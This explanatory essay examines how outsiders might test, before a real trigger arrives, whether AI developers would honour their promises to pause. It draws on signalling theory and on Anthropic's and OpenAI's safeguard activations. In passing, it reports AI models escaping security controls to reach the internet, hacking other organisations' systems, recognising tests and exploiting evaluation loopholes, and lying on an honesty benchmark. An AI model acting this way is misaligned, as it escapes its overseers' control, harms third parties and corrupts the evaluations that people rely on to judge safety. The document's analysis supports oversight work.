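# Testing AI developers' willingness to pause before a real trigger is reached

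## What is a pause trigger, and why test a developer before it is reached?

A pause trigger is an event that requires an AI developer, under a promise it has made, to stop training or using a model, or to withhold the model from release. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI models have made such promises. The promises mostly concern abilities that no model had at the time, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and a company gives up little when it makes one. People who worry about AI risk have begun to ask what evidence anyone could gather, before a trigger is reached, about whether a company would keep its promise.

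### Where work on a model can stop

The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are among the best known developers. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The report divides the work into stages, and a developer can stop at several of them.

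The first big expense is pretraining. Over weeks or months, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and little refinement. A developer can stop a pretraining run or choose not to start one. Anthropic chose the latter in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

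Post-training comes next, and much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the rest. Many recent gains in ability come from this stage, so pausing it can hold back a dangerous skill in an existing model. A developer can also slow down without stopping. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it temporarily slowed its pace in the summer of 2026 to have time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security.

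Once a model works, the developer's own staff can use it, often well before anyone else does. Outsiders know least about this stage. The developer then releases the model, either through a website or programming interface it controls, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The developer can later close an interface, but it cannot recall published weights.

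A pause is a temporary stop in the training or internal use of a model. Withholding means not releasing a model that the developer has already trained. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The distinction matters because a withheld model still exists, so staff may keep using it and a thief may copy its weights.

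Neither term refers to a halt of the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out his company's own slowdown but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who opposes an industry-wide moratorium can still want to know whether one company would hold back one model when it has said it would.

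### From threshold to trigger

A developer sets out its promise in a safety framework, a published document in which it names the model capabilities it considers dangerous and states what it will do when they appear. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of them used such thresholds, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

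OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In biology, a model at the High level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release.

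These documents follow the logic of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US international affairs think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development for as long as that takes. In his example, a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning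 signs appear, before the model has the full ability.

A pause trigger has two parts, a dangerous ability and safeguards that fall short of it, so crossing a threshold is not enough on its own to trigger a pause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons, and released the models with extra safeguards. Under the if-then logic, they did not have to pause if those safeguards were good enough, and the developers themselves were the main judges of that. Anthropic touched on this problem in June 2026, when it wrote that a credible industry-wide pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*).

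Many of the promises go back to an international AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments bound each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the strongest sentence that most of them have signed, the companies promise that "in the extreme" they will not "develop or deploy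 a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

Four more companies have since signed. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting release and eight contained conditions for halting development. These figures don't measure how strong the conditions are, and the scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that most are neither clear nor binding. The figures also predate February 2026, when Anthropic revised its framework and, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes, rolled back its earlier promise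 to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it.

### Why the trigger itself comes too late as a test

A promise to pause is easy to keep while no model is near the threshold, and becomes harder to keep once the trigger is reached. Only a very capable model can cross a high threshold, so the model the developer must hold back is likely to be its best and most valuable, and rivals may be close behind. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its halt of training and evaluation in September 2026 came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards. Anthropic's June post describes the temptation to keep training, since training runs are easy to hide and "whoever continues while others pause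 could inherit the lead". Since 19 November 2026 Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who bought $81 billion of its stock in the listing and would bear part of the cost of a long delay.

If a developer breaks its word at that point, outsiders find out when they can do the least about it. If they had learned a year earlier that the developer would not keep its promise, a legislature could have replaced the promise with a legal duty, and employees or customers could have pressed for a firmer commitment. Once the model is in use, those remedies are slow, and some are no longer available if the developer has published the weights. Outsiders might never learn of a breach during training or internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only in-house.

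Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A government with good grounds for trusting a developer's willingness can leave more to the developer. A government without such grounds can turn to a legal requirement, but a trigger would not allow time to draft and pass a law, which is the reason to test willingness early.

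A developer can also change a promise without breaking it. Anthropic changed its pause commitment in a published revision, as its framework allowed. If a test in 2025 had shown that the company would honour the old wording, the result would now apply to a commitment that no longer stands in that form. Because such evidence can go out of date, a test should probably examine what a company would do as well as what its current document says.

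### Recognition, ability and willingness

When a pause trigger is reached, a developer has to notice it (recognition), be in a position to stop (ability), and choose to stop (willingness). A test may provide evidence about any of these, and people who discuss such tests easily confuse one with another.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would give determined amateurs a model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can run safer versions with harmless stand-ins for the pathogen. These are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on simpler tests that are easier for the model than the real task, such as questions about biology. A poor score is therefore reassuring, but a good score shows only that the model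 might be dangerous, and developers must still judge whether it is. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the "then" part takes effect when tests indicate that the model is close to having the capability.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that seems harmless may show a dangerous ability when somebody rewords the request, trains it a little further or connects it to more tools. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

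A developer's ability to pause depends on authority, technical control and money. Somebody must have the power to stop an expensive training run, and engineers must know where every copy of the model is running. They may also have to regain control of the model. Lotz reports that OpenAI's September halt followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. A company that needs the income from its next model to pay for its data centres might be unable to afford a long pause, however sincere its managers are about pausing.

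The remaining question is whether the people in charge would be willing to accept the loss from pausing if they knew the trigger had occurred and could act on it.

A developer's success at detecting danger, being able to stop, or being willing to stop tells little about the other two. In an invented case, a developer's excellent testing team finds in March that a half-trained model can coach novices through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. Its engineers can freeze the run within an hour, and did so in February because of a cooling fault. But the safeguards are six months from ready, and a rival is about to release a comparable model. The executives decide that the threshold was badly drafted, raise it, and let the run continue. An inspector who had examined the company's tests in January would have praised them, and one who had watched the February shutdown would have correctly reported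 that the company could stop. In a second version of the case, the executives would stop whatever the consequences, but the testers never gave the model the laboratory software that customers will connect to it. The tests therefore find no danger, and the executives never face the choice.

The separation is less clear in practice than in the example. When results fall near a threshold, the developer judges what they mean, so a company that does not want to stop can conclude that nothing it has seen requires it to. Outsiders may not be able to tell that conclusion from an honest mistake by the testing team. A test of willingness therefore has to either make the finding of danger hard to dispute or observe how a company interprets ambiguous results when the stakes are high.

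People who want evidence before the trigger is reached have proposed four sources of it. A pause drill is a rehearsed stop of real training or model use when nobody has found any danger. A halting plan is a written account, open to outside readers, of who would stop training, how, at what cost, and what would allow it to restart. A pre-registered conditional forecast is a forecaster's dated, public probability that a developer will do a particular thing if a stated event occurs, with the rules for judging it fixed beforehand. Lower-tier activations are occasions when a developer has switched on the safeguards its framework requires at a threshold below the one that calls for a pause.

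Events in 2026 added a fifth source, which nobody had to design. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI, and then Anthropic, stopped some of their most advanced training after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. By the end of November, Anthropic had announced a further delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted.

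## What makes a test tell a committed developer from an uncommitted one?

A committed developer would keep its promise to pause when the trigger is reached, and an uncommitted one would not. Outsiders cannot tell directly which kind a company is, and its own executives may not know until they face the losses from pausing. But outsiders can see whether the company switches on its safeguards, runs a drill, or publishes a plan for halting. How much each result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely each kind of developer would be to produce it.

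### The likelihood ratio

A test tells a committed developer from an uncommitted one when committed developers are more likely to pass it. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability that a committed developer would produce it, divided by the probability that an uncommitted one would. If both would pass equally often, the ratio for a pass is 1, and a pass carries no information about commitment, however much the company spent on the test. If committed developers would pass three times as often, the ratio is 3, and an outsider who hears of a pass should triple their odds that the company is committed.

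In an invented example, 200 developers, half of them committed, take an easy test and a hard one. On the easy test, 95 of the committed developers and 80 of the uncommitted ones pass, so 54% of the 175 that pass are committed, compared with 20% of the 25 that fail. On the hard test, 70 of the committed developers and only 20 of the uncommitted ones pass, so 78% of the 90 that pass are committed, compared with 27% of the 110 that fail.

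| | Committed developers that pass | Uncommitted developers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass (from 50%) | Belief after a failure (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Hard test | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% | 27% |

Passing the easy test raises by four points the belief that a developer is committed, while failing lowers it by thirty. Easy tests are informative mainly when a company fails them, which happens one time in eight in this example. Signing the Seoul commitments was probably an easy test. It required little, twenty companies have done it, and outsiders learn little from any one signature. They would have learned much more if a leading developer had refused to sign.

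The hard test is informative whether a developer passes or fails, but 30 of the 110 developers that fail it are committed. They may have been short of money that quarter or thought the exercise a waste of time. Anyone who read a failure as proof of bad faith would be wrong about more than a quarter of the developers that fail.

People who start with different opinions of a company can still agree on how strong a test's evidence is. A pass on the hard test should multiply the odds that the company is committed by 3.5, which moves someone who started at 20% to 47% and someone who started at 80% to 93%. It therefore makes sense to argue about the ratio and leave the starting opinion to the reader.

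Two test results count as separate evidence only if they do not share a cause. Suppose a company passes two hard tests. If passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely among either committed or uncommitted developers, the ratios multiply to 12.25, and belief that the company is committed rises from 50% to 92%. But uncommitted developers that pass may all do so because they want good publicity, and the same motive will get most of them through the next test. If 80% of the uncommitted developers that passed the first test also pass the second, along with 90% of the committed ones, the second pass has a ratio of only 1.125 and raises belief from 78% to 80%. For the same reason, a halt in training, the blog post announcing it and the chief executive's interview about it should count as little more than one observation.

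Medical researchers can measure pass rates like these by trying a new test on patients whose illness a better test has already confirmed. Nobody has a group of AI developers already sorted into committed and uncommitted. Forecasters can estimate the rates, though forecasts conditional on a rare event have their own selection problem. The rates are therefore judgments, and a judgment needs a reason to think that an uncommitted developer would find the test harder to pass. Economists and political scientists have studied such reasons for half a century as signalling. *Signaling*, an entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong, quotes the blogger Yvain's definition of a signal as an action "more likely or less costly if the information is true", which ties their work to the likelihood ratio.

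### Why a promise alone proves little

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action after hearing the sender's message. The two want similar but not identical actions. The sender conveys some information, but only coarsely, and it becomes coarser as their interests move apart.

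Their simplest case applies easily to AI. Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer wants them 0.1 less strict. The regulator can't believe an exact report, because a developer whose model is at 0.8 would report 0.7. The most informative report the regulator can believe is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets restrictions at 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". A developer at 0.8 wants restrictions of 0.7, so it does better by truthfully reporting "above", since 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. If the developer wants restrictions looser by 0.25 or more, nothing it says carries any information.

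A promise to pause is weaker evidence than a report of danger. Committed and uncommitted developers both gain if governments, staff and customers believe they would stop, so both make much the same promise. The bare promise therefore does little to tell them apart, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An admission that a company has weakened its commitment is stronger evidence, because making it harms the company's reputation. When Anthropic rolled back its pause pledge in February 2026, for example, outsiders had good reason to believe that the old pledge no longer held.

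### The separating condition

If talk does not separate committed developers from uncommitted ones, an action might, provided that it suits one kind and not the other. The founding model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Schooling up to a level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones half as much. The employer expects people with at least a certain level of schooling, *y\**, to be the productive ones, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

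A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y\** with the schooling and 1 without it, so these applicants skip it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is better than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though in the model schooling teaches them nothing. If *y\** were 0.8, everyone would study, and if it were 2.5, nobody would, so in either case the employer would learn nothing. Raising *y\** within the range does not sort the applicants any better, and it leaves the more productive ones worse off. Similarly, the most painful test of an AI developer is not always the best one.

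The condition for developers has the same form. The benefit of being believed must exceed the burden of passing the test for a committed developer and fall short of it for an uncommitted one. Being believed can be worth a lot. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, lists some of the parties that would benefit from credible signals: companies that want people to trust them, governments that want citizens to trust the services they use, and rivals that want to know they need not cut corners to keep up.

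Spence's condition is harder to meet with developers than with students. He assumed that the same schooling costs the two kinds of applicant different amounts, but a two-week halt of training leaves the same chips idle whoever orders it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that credibility is worth $2 billion to either kind of developer and the halt costs either kind $300 million. Both will halt, and if the halt is long enough to cost $3 billion, neither will. No length of halt separates them as long as the cost and the reward are the same for both.

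To tell a committed developer from an uncommitted one, a test has to impose a larger net loss on the uncommitted one. A committed developer may get something it wants from the halt itself, such as two weeks in which its engineers work on safeguards, and so lose less overall. Inspection can also separate the two, since a company with something to hide loses more by letting inspectors in. The cleanest method is a penalty that falls only on developers that break their promise. Suppose a developer deposits $5 billion with a third party and forfeits it if it releases a model above the threshold without the required safeguards. A committed developer loses some interest, say $200 million. An uncommitted one that expects to gain $10 billion from such a release, and sees a 60% chance that the occasion will arise, expects to forfeit $3 billion. If being believed is worth $2 billion to each developer,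 only the committed one gains by making the deposit.

Two further assumptions in Spence's model fail here, which makes a test harder to interpret. His employers learn how productive people are some time after hiring them, and correct their beliefs about schooling. Outsiders who misjudge a pause drill get no such correction until a trigger arrives. Spence also restricted his model to people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few and make public statements every month, so they can build one. An uncommitted developer can keep small promises for years to have a good reputation when the large one comes due, so a long record of keeping minor promises is weaker evidence than it looks.

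A signal may also reveal one trait and not another, as Spence remarks in a footnote about different kinds of job. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused the department on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal was expensive, and a company with no principles about military use would probably have given way. But Anthropic dropped its pause promise at about the same time, so the refusal was a poor guide to whether it would keep that promise.

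### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists used Spence's idea to explain how governments convince one another that they mean a threat or a promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which uses money they can't recover whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie their own hands by making a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they fail to follow through.

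For an AI developer, a voluntary halt with no penalty attached is mostly a sunk cost. As described above, sunk costs are a weak test because they are the same for committed and uncommitted developers. The deposit in the earlier example ties the developer's hands, which costs more for a developer that plans to break its promise. This works only if somebody notices the breach and penalizes the developer, so a pledge that a company can rewrite without consequence doesn't tie its hands.

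The political scientist Kai Quek added two more mechanisms in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and tested all four in experiments. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The last column of the table below applies the separating condition to their categories.

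| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An example from the study | Does an uncommitted developer pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Yes, if somebody notices the breach and punishes it |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in facilities for testing | Not as a rule |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the promise | Continuing verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres | Possibly, since it may want to stop paying, and outsiders may see that |
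| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Not if the investment pays off commercially |

The study defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs less well, because a company that has built a testing facility has paid for it whether or not it later backs down.

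One of the three case studies by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner concerns AI companies. OpenAI published a system card, a long account of GPT-4's risks, when it launched the model in March 2023. They thought this a weak signal because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They thought better of Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company put out a similar product. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they write that by waiting, Anthropic was "showing its willingness to avoid" the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They class the revenue Anthropic lost by waiting as an installment cost.

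The delay probably lost Anthropic customers, and a company that cared only about being first would not have accepted that. But it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would pause at a trigger, because a young company with an unfinished product has ordinary reasons to wait, and some uncommitted developers would have done the same. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, and ended it once a rival had released something comparable. At a real trigger, a developer would have to keep pausing despite such a release. The delay showed what Anthropic would do while nobody else was in the market, when waiting is easier.

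Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, was cautious about the corporate cases, telling Axios (2023) that it was not yet clear how well companies' signals were working. He said that an assurance with no cost to the company is a problem, and that the study offered ways of signalling that cost something "if you back away".

### A sincere developer may still defect

The tests described so far measure, at best, what a developer intends today. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a sincere intention can fail. In their best-known example, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed the announcement, nobody would build, and the government would never have to act on it. But people expect the government to want to protect the houses once they are standing,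 so they build, and the government builds the dams. Its aims have not changed, but refusing to pay for dams stopped being the best plan once the houses were there. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

A promise to pause has the same structure. The developer gains goodwill early on, and by the time the trigger arrives, only the downside of pausing is left. Keeping the promise would still protect the developer's reputation for future promises, but a company that believes the present race is decisive may not care much about that.

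Circumstances also change between a test and a real trigger, mostly in ways that make pausing harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies by July 2026, which acknowledged that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Some of those companies had promised at Seoul to do so if the danger were great enough. Both statements may have been sincere. A developer that would pause only if its rivals did will pass any test held while those rivals aren't pushing ahead.

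Suppose the 200 invented developers are instead split into 100 that sincerely intend today to stop at the trigger and 100 that do not. Suppose also that 60 of the sincere developers would still stop when the trigger came, and none of the insincere ones would. Then 60 of the 200 are committed, or 30%. Of the 90 that pass the hard test, 42 are committed, or 47%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 3.5 to about 2. Even a perfect test of sincerity could not justify more than 60% confidence that a developer is committed. The only way to raise that limit is to increase the share of sincere developers that would still stop when the trigger came.

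### Steps that bind the insincere

The reply to this objection is that some steps work without revealing anyone's intentions, by changing what is in a developer's interest to do when the trigger is reached. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, a draft on how such institutions influence states, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars of international relations had often confused. Signalling tells others what a party wants, while commitment changes what it will be in that party's interest to do. Kydland and Prescott similarly concluded that governments should follow fixed rules rather than choose whichever policy looks best each time.

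In the deposit example, suppose the uncommitted developer's gain from releasing the model turns out to be $4 billion instead of $10 billion. It would then hold the model back rather than forfeit $5 billion, even if its chief executive agreed to the deposit purely for publicity or a new chief executive thinks the arrangement foolish. If the same company had spent $5 billion on a voluntary halt the year before, that money would not affect the decision, because it would be gone either way. Outsiders can learn about a developer from a sunk cost like this, but it does not commit the developer to anything.

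Some binding steps are stronger than others. The deposit would not prevent a release worth $10 billion. The arrangement also needs an enforcer whom the developer cannot replace or win over, and OpenAI has tried one that failed. Murdick recalled in the Axios interview that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had often reassured governments by pointing out that the board could fire him, which Murdick counted as a costly signal. The board did fire him in November 2023. According to The Decoder, he returned four and a half days later under pressure from Microsoft and the staff, and Toner, a board member who also co-wrote the CSET study, lost her seat. The dismissal was about whether the board could trust Altman, not about a dangerous model, but it showed that a power that looked binding on paper could fail within a week.

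The more developers take a binding step, the less it distinguishes committed developers from uncommitted ones. If a law required every frontier developer to make the deposit, making it wouldn't show which companies were sincere. Outsiders would also care less which ones were, because the deposit would restrain them all.

### Five questions for any test

Nobody can measure the pass rates, so outsiders have to estimate them from how a test works. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists three things to consider when a company signals good intent: how easily it could send the signal without doing what the signal stands for, how context changes the signal's meaning, and how that meaning drifts once people have a motive to exploit it. The five questions below apply these concerns to a promise to pause.

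1. Would it cost an uncommitted developer more than it gains? The gain includes publicity, goodwill among regulators and staff who might otherwise have left. The cost should leave out anything the company would have spent anyway. If the sum comes out in the uncommitted developer's favour, it will pass too, and the likelihood ratio will be near 1.

2. Did someone else fix the timing or the baseline beforehand? A developer that picks the date can pause while it waits for new chips. One that supplies its own baseline can announce a three-month delay to a model that was running three months late. In both cases the company seems to have given something up and has lost nothing.

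3. Can outsiders see the result? A company that fails in private pays no price for failing, and it can publish only the tests it passes. Openness has its own costs, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs that signallers have to manage. A trusted inspector who reports only pass or fail may be enough.

4. Are the stakes comparable to those at the real trigger? A company that gives up a week of work on a minor model has shown that it will pay that much. The further this falls short of the price at the trigger, the more uncommitted developers will pass the test and then break the promise.

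5. Can the developer change the terms afterwards? On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was at the same time slowing the release of its Astra model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's Critical threshold. A document written when the dangers were theoretical may well need rewriting, and the new version could turn out stricter. But a company that can redraft the threshold while a model is sitting on it can keep its word by changing what the word requires.

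## Do safeguards switched on at lower danger levels show what a developer would do at higher ones?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both switched on extra safeguards because a new model might have a dangerous ability. These lower-tier activations were decisions about valuable products, made under the same documents in which the companies promised to pause. How well a company's record at one level predicts whether it will keep to its framework at the next depends largely on what the lower level required it to give up.

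### Anthropic's Level 3 protections

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under Level 2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had passed this threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

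On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 protections. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a biological weapon. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards whether or not tests showed a need for them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for requiring the protections, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below it.

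The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that would help someone make a biological weapon. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that reliably defeat a model's safety measures. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report such tricks and exempted some vetted customers from the blocking. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. One required a second employee to approve any access to the weights. Another, which Anthropic called preliminary, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The goal was to eventually make stealing the weights take long enough for the thief to be caught.

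Anthropic called the extra computing cost of the classifiers "moderate" and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate requests. Security work occupied 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% that it had expected Level 3 to require. Coordinating the work was probably a bigger burden. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes how the classifiers needed help from teams across the company that had other priorities. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very like the policy. Anthropic announced no delay to the launch and switched on the safeguards when it released the model.

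### A change of terms eight days earlier

On 14 May, Anthropic had narrowed the Level 3 security standard. Under the old wording, the only attackers the company did not have to resist were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

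Critics did not think the change was minor. They argued that a large share of the technical staff might have such access, and that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often get in by taking over an employee's account. They also suspected that Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard and that the company changed the standard to avoid breaching it. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the theft of weights contributes little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, which Level 3 addresses. Others pointed out that people understand a risk better as it gets closer, and that an unbiased company might then decide it had set the bar too high.

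Karnofsky's later account partly supports both sides. He writes that some people thought the aim was to stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the old wording could be read as requiring more than the company could do, and the new wording required less than it was already doing. A committed developer might have made this change because the old standard was a mistake, but outsiders could not tell this from the edit alone, since an uncommitted developer might have made the same change because the standard was inconvenient.

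Another complaint was about Level 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* says Anthropic promised in 2023 to define that level by the time it reached Level 3. The policy in force in May 2025 listed the abilities that would call for Level 4 but left the safeguards for a future update. Defenders replied that the promise had covered only the thresholds. Either way, Anthropic activated Level 3 before it had written down what Level 4 would require, so nobody could yet judge how hard it would be to meet.

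### OpenAI's High level in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI faced a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run software on a user's behalf. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI says it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent was OpenAI's first product at that level and launched while companies were competing to build such agents.

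Outside readers disagreed about how much the evidence had changed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reported that the agent did about as well on OpenAI's danger tests as o3, an earlier model that the company had not treated as High. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the agent appeared riskier than previous models on certain safety tests. If the scores were much the same, OpenAI may have waited to call a model High until it had the safeguards in place. But a model that can use a browser and a terminal may be more dangerous than one with the same scores and fewer tools, which would justify the High label.

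The High level called for protections against misuse and for stronger security. For the first time, OpenAI argued that a product was safe because of its safeguards, not because the model lacked dangerous abilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommends the precautionary classification to other developers as a model in *Risky Business*, along with OpenAI's outside testing and monitoring. How much OpenAI gave up is hard to judge from outside, but it still launched the product. Three months earlier, it had added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival develops a dangerous model without adequate ones. When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, it could reuse much of what it had built for the agent.

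The classification of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was more contentious. OpenAI released it in February 2026 as its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher criticizes the release in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. She argues that the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its operators do not share. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

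OpenAI's defence was that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous. OpenAI may be right about what it intended, and it did disclose the problem. But its reading made the safeguards depend on an ability it could not reliably detect. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, a model counted as having an ability if the developer could not rule it out. OpenAI resolved the doubt in the way that let it release the model with fewer safeguards, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

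### xAI's honesty threshold and Google's unannounced model

None of these frameworks told the developer to withhold a model at the lower level if the safeguards were ready. In contrast, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, which lied 71.9% of the time on it.

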